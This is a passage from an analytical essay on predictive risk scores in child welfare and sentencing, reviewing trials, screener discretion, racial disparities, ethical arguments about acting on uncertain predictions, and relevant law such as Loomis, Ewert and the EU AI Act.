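They used the children whose scores had stayed hidden. Where the workers' decision matched what the algorithm would have recommended, the outcome was already known. If the workers had investigated a child the algorithm would have skipped, the authors assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. If the workers had not investigated a child the algorithm would have picked, the authors tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

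These assumptions favor the algorithm. Even so, under realistic values, children did slightly better when workers used the score than when the algorithm decided alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison therefore gives no sign that workers made outcomes worse, but it doesn't show that they improved them. Using the algorithm alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, without any clear reduction in harm to them.

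Grimon and Mills also looked at children with a score of 20 whom the teams decided not to investigate. When the score was hidden from the team, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When the team could see the score, the index was only about 0.1 above, though the difference isn't quite significant (p = 0.07). This suggests that teams with the score could pick out high-scoring children who were in little danger, so a rule requiring them to investigate every child who scored 20 would have added little.

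A second randomized trial, reported in Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026), found a different pattern in 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors could see a score, more of the highest-risk children entered foster care or received services, little changed for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The drop in reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than hospital visits, because a child in foster care may be less likely to be reported again whether or not the removal was justified.

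Both trials suggest that workers with a score do better than workers without one. The trials differ on how the score helps. It changed what happened to high-risk children in Northampton, but it didn't change how often such children were investigated in Colorado.

### Can workers tell when a score is wrong?

A technical fault in Allegheny gave researchers an unusual chance to find out. For a time, the tool showed screeners some miscalculated scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was a wrong estimate of the risk. This was true even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The screeners had no warning that anything was wrong, so the result is good evidence that they weren't simply obeying the number. (Chouldechova has also worked with the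 tool's developers, including on the study of hospital injuries.)

Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals and that the displayed score was usually close to the correct one. The study therefore provides little evidence about how screeners would handle large errors.

Reading a family's file can help a screener catch only one kind of wrong score, the kind that doesn't match the family's records. If the records justify a 19 but the screen shows a 9, a screener who has just read about four earlier investigations may well notice the mistake. But if the tool correctly shows a 19 and the family keeps its children despite the high score, nothing in the file could have warned the screener.

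Screeners also get little chance to learn from their decisions. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners normally don't find out what happened to the families they assessed, except in the rare cases where a child died or nearly died. A screener can work for years without learning how many of the families they dismissed later had a child removed. The county could send each screener a summary of past decisions and outcomes, though the outcomes of investigated families would partly reflect the investigation.

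Workers may think about uncertainty differently from the people who build the tools. Kawakami and colleagues showed 12 Allegheny screeners and supervisors ideas for redesigning the display. One design listed what had happened in similar past cases, and another displayed a warning when few past families resembled the current one. The workers welcomed designs that gave them more understanding and control, but were uncomfortable with comparing cases and with statistical ideas of uncertainty.

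Their discomfort is understandable, because a screener has to decide about one family, not a hundred. But a worker who sees no point in asking what happened to similar families has no good basis for deciding how much weight to give the score. Inadequate training may be part of the problem, since the same researchers found in an earlier field study that workers had received little training or information about how the model works.

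### How much depends on who takes the call

Workers' mistakes matter more because workers differ, which makes the mistakes harder for the county to correct for. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compares Allegheny screeners who faced referrals with the same characteristics and the same score. Senior screeners consistently chose to investigate more often than junior and temporary ones.

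Experience may have made the senior screeners better at recognising danger, or it may have made them too cautious. Either way, a family's chance of being investigated depended partly on who answered the phone, even though all the screeners had the same tool. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, note that the same official can also decide inconsistently over time, and that such variation undermines a basic notion of legality.

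There is some evidence that the tool made racial gaps in decisions to investigate more similar across Allegheny's screeners. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated how much more often each of 29 screeners chose to investigate referrals involving Black children than those involving White children. This gap varied much less between screeners after the county introduced the tool, mainly because fewer of them had very large gaps. But a screener needed only 20 calls in each period to be included, so some of the variation was probably chance.

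The tool also reduced the average gap by about 3 percentage points. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were about 11 points more likely to be investigated. Among children with the same likelihood of entering foster care within six months if left at home, the gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by roughly half, although that estimate is less certain.

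Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who co-wrote the study, helped build the tool and have interests in a data consulting company. The study compares periods before and after the tool's introduction, so something else that changed in 2016 could explain part of the result. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that such methods are less robust than a randomized trial. It summarizes an earlier evaluation by Stanford, which had no stake in the tool. That evaluation suggested that accuracy had improved mainly for White children.

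The gap shrank most among high-risk referrals, where the software defaults to an investigation. It fell by 6 points in this group, and the improvement lasted, whereas the overall gap dropped sharply at first but widened again in later years. The clearest gains therefore came where the software limited discretion, which fits poorly with the view that discretion makes an uncertain score safe to use. A drawback of the default was that the county investigated more high-risk families who then had no child removed within six months.

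Other researchers credit the workers instead. Saxena and Guha report that Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that the Allegheny tool's own recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this compares real decisions with a theoretical system, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The two findings are compatible, because a tool may reduce some screeners' biases while the screeners correct some of the bias in its recommendations. The estimates from Colorado also suggest this.

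### Do the benefits last elsewhere?

The results are weaker when researchers look beyond a few closely studied counties. Haim and Vaithianathan summarize a 2024 study of 121 US counties by Eiermann, which found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments where agencies used predictive risk models. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased. These agencies used the models after they had decided to investigate, so the study doesn't contradict the Colorado trial. County totals could also hide a benefit to a small number of children. Still, if such tools reliably produced large improvements wherever agencies adopted them, we might expect some sign of it in 121 counties.

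Haim and Vaithianathan's study suggests that the effects of showing teams a score can fade. In a large county in the western United States, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, because of a technical limitation. The study compared the two using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each pairing a person with a referral. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the others to a less intrusive type of assessment. The effects were modest, did not extend to higher-risk referrals and were concentrated in the first months. Vaithianathan helps develop these tools, so the researchers had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

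Fading would be a particular problem if scores work mainly by focusing workers' attention, as Grimon and Mills suspect. Workers may discuss a new score in the first month but only glance at it in the twentieth. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months, longer than many experiments but short compared with how long a county uses its software. An agency could check for fading by continuing to hide the score in a small random share of cases, where the law and its own rules allow it.

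### When the tool makes more work

In the Colorado trial, the county already had the records and a worker only had to look up the score. Many tools require more work from staff. Saxena and Guha draw on two years of ethnographic research at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin. Caseworkers there had to collect information about families, enter it into algorithms, and use the results in important decisions.

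The researchers found that badly functioning tools disrupted caseworkers' professional practice and the running of the agency, and led to inconsistent and unreliable decisions. Caseworkers had to get disrupted procedures and decisions back on track, which the researchers call *repair work*, on top of their other duties. A tool meant to reduce uncertainty created new uncertainties for them, such as whether its result made sense and what to do if it didn't.

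When a tool calculates its score from a caseworker's ratings, the score partly repeats the caseworker's own opinion, so the caseworker is not a fully independent check on it. If the score then matches their view, they may become more confident without having learned anything. This is less of a concern in Allegheny or Colorado, where the score comes mostly from older records, although earlier caseworkers' judgments shaped many of those records.

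Saxena and Guha define algorithms broadly, including tools much simpler than the models in the trials. Their ethnography also has no comparison group, so it can't measure how many decisions got worse. But a trial that counts hospital visits can easily miss the problems they describe. For example, time spent repairing a tool's mistakes reduces the time available for families, but doesn't appear in hospital records.

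One simple tool at the Wisconsin agency did lead to better outcomes for families. It was built around caseworkers' own decisions and trauma-informed care, and the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. An agency that budgets only for the software may therefore add work without improving outcomes.

### Blame after a tragedy

A child's death after a dismissed call can change how everyone at an agency makes decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan expect agencies to investigate too much, because failing to prevent a tragedy brings bad publicity and political pressure. Saxena and Guha note that agencies also face criticism for the harm done to children they remove. But that harm is rarely as sudden as a death or as easy to trace to one decision.

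In the earlier example, a perfect screener lowered the average loss from 0.84 to 0.64 by dismissing the calls from families with a 6 percent risk. Suppose that after a tragedy, fear of blame leads the screener to treat a missed case as 99 times as bad as a needless investigation. The threshold drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, so the screener investigates every family in the group. The screener still has all the information the model lacks, but it no longer changes any decision. If the county's original weighting of the two errors was right, the average loss is back at 0.84.

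A score can add to the pressure. A supervisor who dismisses a call with a score of 19 leaves a record that will look terrible if the child is later hurt. Kawakami and colleagues found that organizational pressure affected how much Allegheny's workers relied on the score. If workers follow high scores mainly to protect themselves, the agency pays for human review without getting much of the judgment that was supposed to justify it.

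Some tragedies will follow good decisions. If screeners correctly dismiss calls involving 1,000 families, each with a 6 percent risk, about 60 of those families will still experience the predicted event. Someone who reviews one of those 60 files will probably find a warning sign, because many of the other 940 files contain similar signs. To judge the screener fairly, a reviewer would have to read files from both groups without knowing how each case ended.

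Reviewing ordinary decisions would also let screeners learn from more than disasters. Haim and Vaithianathan cite research suggesting that quality checks, peer review and training tend to improve officials' decisions more than correcting them afterwards does. An agency could have two workers independently assess a random sample of calls each month and discuss their disagreements. This would show how often a family's treatment depends on which worker takes the call, though it wouldn't make any family's future easier to predict.

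## Whether officials may act on uncertain predictions about a person

Even a careful worker using a good predictive score will often be wrong about a family. Some critics want agencies to justify predictive tools before using them, while others want officials to be more certain before making decisions that would do more harm. Defenders of the tools reply that officials have to make decisions about families with or without a score.

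### Tools that can't do what their makers promise

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of tools. "Predictive optimization" is their name for using machine learning to predict an event in someone's life and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight tools closely, including Allegheny's and COMPAS. Their argument runs roughly like this:

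1. The public has accepted these tools because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A tool that fails to deliver these can't be a legitimate way to exercise power over people.
2. The tools share seven flaws that keep them from delivering, and one of these is that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately.
3. The flaws come from the approach itself, so better engineering won't remove them.
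4. Everyone should therefore presume that such a tool is illegitimate until its developers show otherwise.

The evidence on the limits to prediction is uneven. COMPAS had access to 137 features but did barely better than a simple formula with two. The maker of a hospital sepsis prediction tool claimed an AUC of 76 to 83 percent, but a later study measured 63 percent. For Allegheny, Wang and colleagues cite only the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which they count as partial evidence. A better example of a broken promise is the developers' 2017 claim that the Allegheny tool was about as accurate as a mammogram, at 77 percent, which the county later corrected to 70 percent.

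Whether the argument succeeds depends on what an agency has promised. If a county says only that its tool ranks families better than a checklist, and publishes how many children with high scores did not enter care, the tool's limited accuracy doesn't show that the county misled anyone. This is a strong reply to the first two premises, at least on accuracy, and Wang and colleagues partly allow for it. They say their critique has less force when a score is one of several factors in a decision. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

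The reply doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' claim about the burden of proof, because a county has the records and can run a trial, while a family usually doesn't even know its score. Wang and colleagues want stronger justification when a government makes the decision, the person has no choice, the consequences are severe, and the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A child welfare investigation meets all four conditions. The abstract of the version they published in 2024 argues that predictive tools fail on their own terms, and no longer that they are presumptively illegitimate.

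Frequent errors also make it more important that people can challenge a decision. Wang and colleagues point out that explaining the data and the model and hearing appeals takes time that the tool was supposed to save. When Allegheny's tool showed miscalculated scores to screeners, the families couldn't object because they didn't know about the error.

Some objections to acting on predictions would remain even if the predictions improved. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers whether COMPAS would be just if it had no racial disparities. Detaining people before trial for crimes they might commit is arguably still unjust, because it fails to respect them as responsible agents. Narayanan, who co-wrote the earlier paper, calls this an important debate and doesn't take a side. Taking a child from parents because of what the parents might do raises the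 same problem.

### More harm requires more certainty

Cen and Raghavan point out that every rule learned from data gets some people wrong. An agency can't identify these exceptions in advance, because if it could, it would already have corrected the rule. More detail about each person may reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, but it can't remove chance. Cen and Raghavan add the moral premise that the more a decision would harm someone, the more certain the decision-maker must be that this person isn't an exception. Some decisions are therefore too harmful for any prediction to justify, however detailed the records.

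An extreme example is confining a newborn for life because the child might one day commit murder. Most people would oppose this even if officials used every fact available at birth, because so much of what will shape the child's life hasn't happened yet. A two-year prediction about a family has the same problem on a smaller scale, since there is less time for unexpected events.

Some of the uncertainty comes from people's freedom to act differently from others like them. Cen and Raghavan argue that a college that rejects an applicant because similar students did badly holds the applicant responsible for those students' performance. A mother with a 20 percent risk of losing a child could likewise object that she is being held responsible for what other families did. Of 100 families like hers, 20 lost a child, but she may do what the other 80 did.

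This is a right to proper care, not to a correct prediction. An official who takes proper care can be mistaken without violating it. A judge who sentenced people by flipping a coin would wrong every defendant, including those whose sentences turned out to be appropriate.

One objection is that all evidence relies on generalizations. A doctor who says that a fracture looks deliberate is comparing it with other children's fractures. Cen and Raghavan agree that people also reason from averages, and they want more caution about data-driven rules rather than a ban, partly because the same rule can repeat its mistakes on a large scale. But they don't say how to measure harm or how much certainty each level of harm requires, so a county can't work out from their principle where to set a threshold.

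Child welfare poses a harder problem because the child may also be an exception, in real danger despite the family's low score. Cen and Raghavan's procedure for challenging decisions, modeled on US employment discrimination law, can partly account for this. The person first shows that the agency failed to weigh the harm, the individual details or the uncertainty properly. The agency can answer that it couldn't have decided differently without great expense or disproportionate harm to others. The person can still win by describing a better procedure that avoids both. When parents challenge an investigation, the county could cite the danger to the child in its answer, but it would have to show that a less intrusive procedure wouldn't have protected the child equally well.

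### Officials have to decide anyway

Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, defend the Allegheny tool in a review that the county published. Their case rests on a comparison:

1. The county has to decide which calls to investigate, with or without a tool.
2. Every method makes mistakes, so the right comparison is with the other methods available and not with perfection.
3. The tool makes fewer mistakes than checklists or even very good professionals, and its error rates are easier to establish.
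4. Fewer mistakes mean fewer families under needless suspicion and fewer children left in danger.
5. The county may therefore use the tool, and choosing a less accurate method would itself be ethically questionable.

In its reply, *Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with the reviewers and repeated their warning of "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

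The first premise is true of a hotline, where somebody has to respond to each call, but not of a model that scores every newborn. Without the model, nobody at the county would assess most of those families. Dare and Gambrill themselves treat this difference as morally important. Unlike a birth, a call gives the county some reason to look into a family's records.

The third premise was weaker in April 2017 than it seemed, because the developers had not yet corrected their accuracy figure. The Colorado trial has since provided better support, but only for using scores as an aid to judgment.

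The claim that fewer mistakes mean less harm also needs more support. A tool could make fewer mistakes overall while shifting more of them onto families who use public clinics. Allegheny's developers left some features out of the model for newborns because those features may not be available for every family. In doing so, they acted on an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument, which Dare and Gambrill had earlier found hard to conceive of.

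The comparison should include simple categories as well as an unaided screener. Wang and colleagues suggest categories like the age groups that US states used for early COVID-19 vaccinations, which people could understand, plan around and argue about. A county could similarly investigate every call about an infant. This would ignore a lot of useful information, but parents would know exactly why an investigator had come.

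Dare and Gambrill attach conditions to their approval. The response to a high score should be supportive and as unintrusive as possible, the services must work, and the county must pay for enough staff. Workers mustn't treat a high-scoring family as though it had already harmed a child. A county that meets none of these conditions can't rely on their argument, no matter how accurate its tool is.

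They also reply to the worry that a tool trained on biased records will repeat the bias. They contrast police searches based on past searches of similar people, which do nothing to help the people searched, with a high score at the hotline, which leads to a home visit that can reveal whether the family is fine or needs help. The distinction is fair, but it makes an investigation sound gentler than it is. In *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, a review of the county's later plan to score newborns, Veale (2019) points out that opening an investigation uses state power against a private citizen, even if an algorithm only partly informed the decision.

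### Which decisions suit prediction?

Munro (2019) argues in *Predictive analytics in child protection* that no single verdict can apply to all uses of predictive tools, because agencies use them for different decisions. The main decisions are which families to offer early help, which reports to investigate, and whether to remove a child or return one home.

How often a tool's flags are right depends on the base rate, which is one reason it matters what decision the tool is used for. In Munro's example, a third of the flags are right if 10 percent of families are abusive, and three quarters are right if 40 percent are. This favors using a tool on families somebody has already reported, because abuse is more common among them. The advantage may be smaller than the example suggests, because reported families probably resemble one another more than families in general do, which makes the abusive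 ones harder to identify.

Before an agency screens families for early help, Munro wants it to ask the same questions as a doctor planning a screening program: whether the test is accurate enough, whether effective services exist, and whether the agency can afford them for all the families it flags by mistake. Even well-meant screening can do harm. During an English trial of a national database of children, one head teacher illegally used the database to reject applicants who were known to social services.

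An agency that removes children based on a prediction also can't learn how often such predictions are wrong.

Munro concluded in 2019 that the tools seemed to create more problems than benefits. The trials published since then weaken that conclusion for decisions about which reports to investigate, but they didn't test whether officials should remove a child on the basis of a score. Munro also passes on a suggestion that agencies adopt such systems for a fixed period, such as three years, and then consider abolishing them if the results are disappointing. This would be a sensible precaution, especially if showing workers a score becomes less useful over time.

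### One score, two decisions

Suppose two families each have a score of 20 percent. The county offers one family home visits and asks a judge to remove the other family's child because of the score.

It matters what the 20 percent refers to. Most child welfare tools predict removals, and a 20 percent chance that a judge will remove a child is no reason for a judge to do it. To give the score its best chance, suppose it is the risk that the child will be seriously harmed within two years if nobody steps in. Suppose also that home visits prevent half of the harm, and that foster care prevents all of it and does no damage of its own to a child who needed protection. For every 100 such families, the results would be:

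| | Home visits | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Children protected from serious harm | 10 | 20 |
| Children still seriously harmed | 10 | 0 |
| Families who didn't need the intervention | 80 | 80 |

The prediction is wrong equally often in both columns, and removal protects twice as many children. So accuracy can't explain why only the visits seem acceptable.

Adding up the harms may not explain it either. If serious harm to a child counts as more than eight times as bad as a needless removal, the removals lead to less total harm than the visits. A county that cared only about the total would then have to take all 100 children from their parents.

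Cen and Raghavan's principle explains why the removals would be wrong. Removal does grave harm to parents and children, and the county would inflict it on 80 families without evidence that any one of them was more likely than not to harm a child. Dare and Gambrill's defense doesn't support the removals either, because home visits are a less intrusive response. Wang and colleagues would require the strongest justification for removal, and a score of 20 percent is far too low to provide it.

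The drawback of this principle is that 10 of the children will be seriously harmed. Officials can reduce this number without removing every child, because visitors can report signs of danger. A judge would then have evidence about that particular family instead of a rate for families like it.

A judge who relies on a doctor's opinion also acts on a probability, and should normally hesitate for the same reason if the doctor's evidence leaves only a 20 percent chance of serious harm. But parents can dispute the doctor's reading of an X-ray or explain how the injury happened. When a statistical prediction is based on 10,000 other families, parents can correct mistakes in their own records, but they can't explain what happened to those families.

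The home visits are much easier to justify, though they need safeguards. Allegheny planned its model for newborns partly because about 65 percent of children in fatal incidents had never been referred to the county, so a hotline tool couldn't have helped them. Veale approved of the services being voluntary but recommended that the county pledge never to use the scores to start investigations. Veale also wanted another way into the program, such as a health worker's judgment, for families whose needs don't show up in the data. Even a voluntary service can expose a family's score, because neighbors who know that only high-scoring families are offered it can guess that anyone who accepts scored high. *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020) describes how the county took Veale's review and a second one into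 account.

An investigation falls between a voluntary visit and a removal in severity, and this is where the three arguments conflict. The defenders can say that officials investigate to find out whether a family is an exception. The critics can say that an investigation already harms the family and may turn up unrelated reasons to remove a child. A score of 20 percent therefore seems a better reason to find out more about a family than to conclude anything about it. Allegheny hides the score from investigators, which helps keep it from influencing their conclusions.

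### What the law requires

The best-known US case on risk scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), also raised the issue of whether people can answer the evidence against them. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores warned that they weren't meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, but the judge cited them when ruling out probation.

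Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that he had a right to an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that the judge had other reasons for it. The court ruled that judges may consider a risk score, but that it can't be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community.

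The court also required the scores to come with written warnings to judges, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported. The warnings state that the company keeps secret how COMPAS calculates scores, and that the scores can identify high-risk groups but not particular high-risk individuals. They also state that COMPAS wasn't developed for sentencing, that it has had no validation study for Wisconsin, and that studies suggest it may rate a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.

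A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score is uncertain, but not how uncertain. Knowing how many of 100 people with the same score went on to reoffend would help more. Cen and Raghavan cite critics who say that judges can't tell from such warnings how much to discount a score. They also object that the court put too much of the burden on Loomis to verify the information that went into the assessment.

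The Supreme Court of Canada put more of the burden on the government in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools because nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate as possible. The court ruled that this duty covers the tools' results, and that the prison service had breached it by using the tools for years without checking whether they worked for Indigenous people. Ewert didn't have to prove that the tools were biased. But the court rejected his constitutional claims, and it didn't require the prison service to state how uncertain any one prisoner's score was.

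The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more detailed rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act's list doesn't name child protection, so a hotline tool may not count. Developers of high-risk systems must state how accurate a system is, which measures they used, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. The officials who oversee it must be able to understand its limits and disregard its output. Most of these rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for this kind of system, so agencies need to check which date applies.

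An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office required US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The memo doesn't bind counties, but the constitutional right to due process does. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human judgment and ask for a person to review them. That rule mostly wouldn't cover a hotline where a supervisor makes each decision. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator addresses individual uncertainty more directly, advising organizations to record a prediction about someone as a statistical guess, not a fact.

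Most of these rules concern the tool's accuracy in general. They require much less information about the uncertainty of one person's prediction:

| | About the tool | About one person's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Warnings about secrecy, validation and possible racial disparities | A warning that the score describes a group |
| *Ewert* | Reasonable steps to check that the tool works for the people it assesses | No statement of uncertainty |
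| EU AI Act | Stated accuracy and known limits | An explanation of the tool's role in some decisions, but no statement of uncertainty |
| UK guidance | Checks on statistical accuracy | A label that marks the prediction as a guess |

A county could meet every requirement in the middle column without telling a supervisor what is missing from a particular family's file. A duty to disclose individual uncertainty would have to cover different facts, such as which records the county lacks and how often the predicted event happened to families with similar files. Under Frohnapfel's proposal, suppliers would also report how often equally accurate models disagree about a person. Agencies can provide much of this information without waiting for a law.
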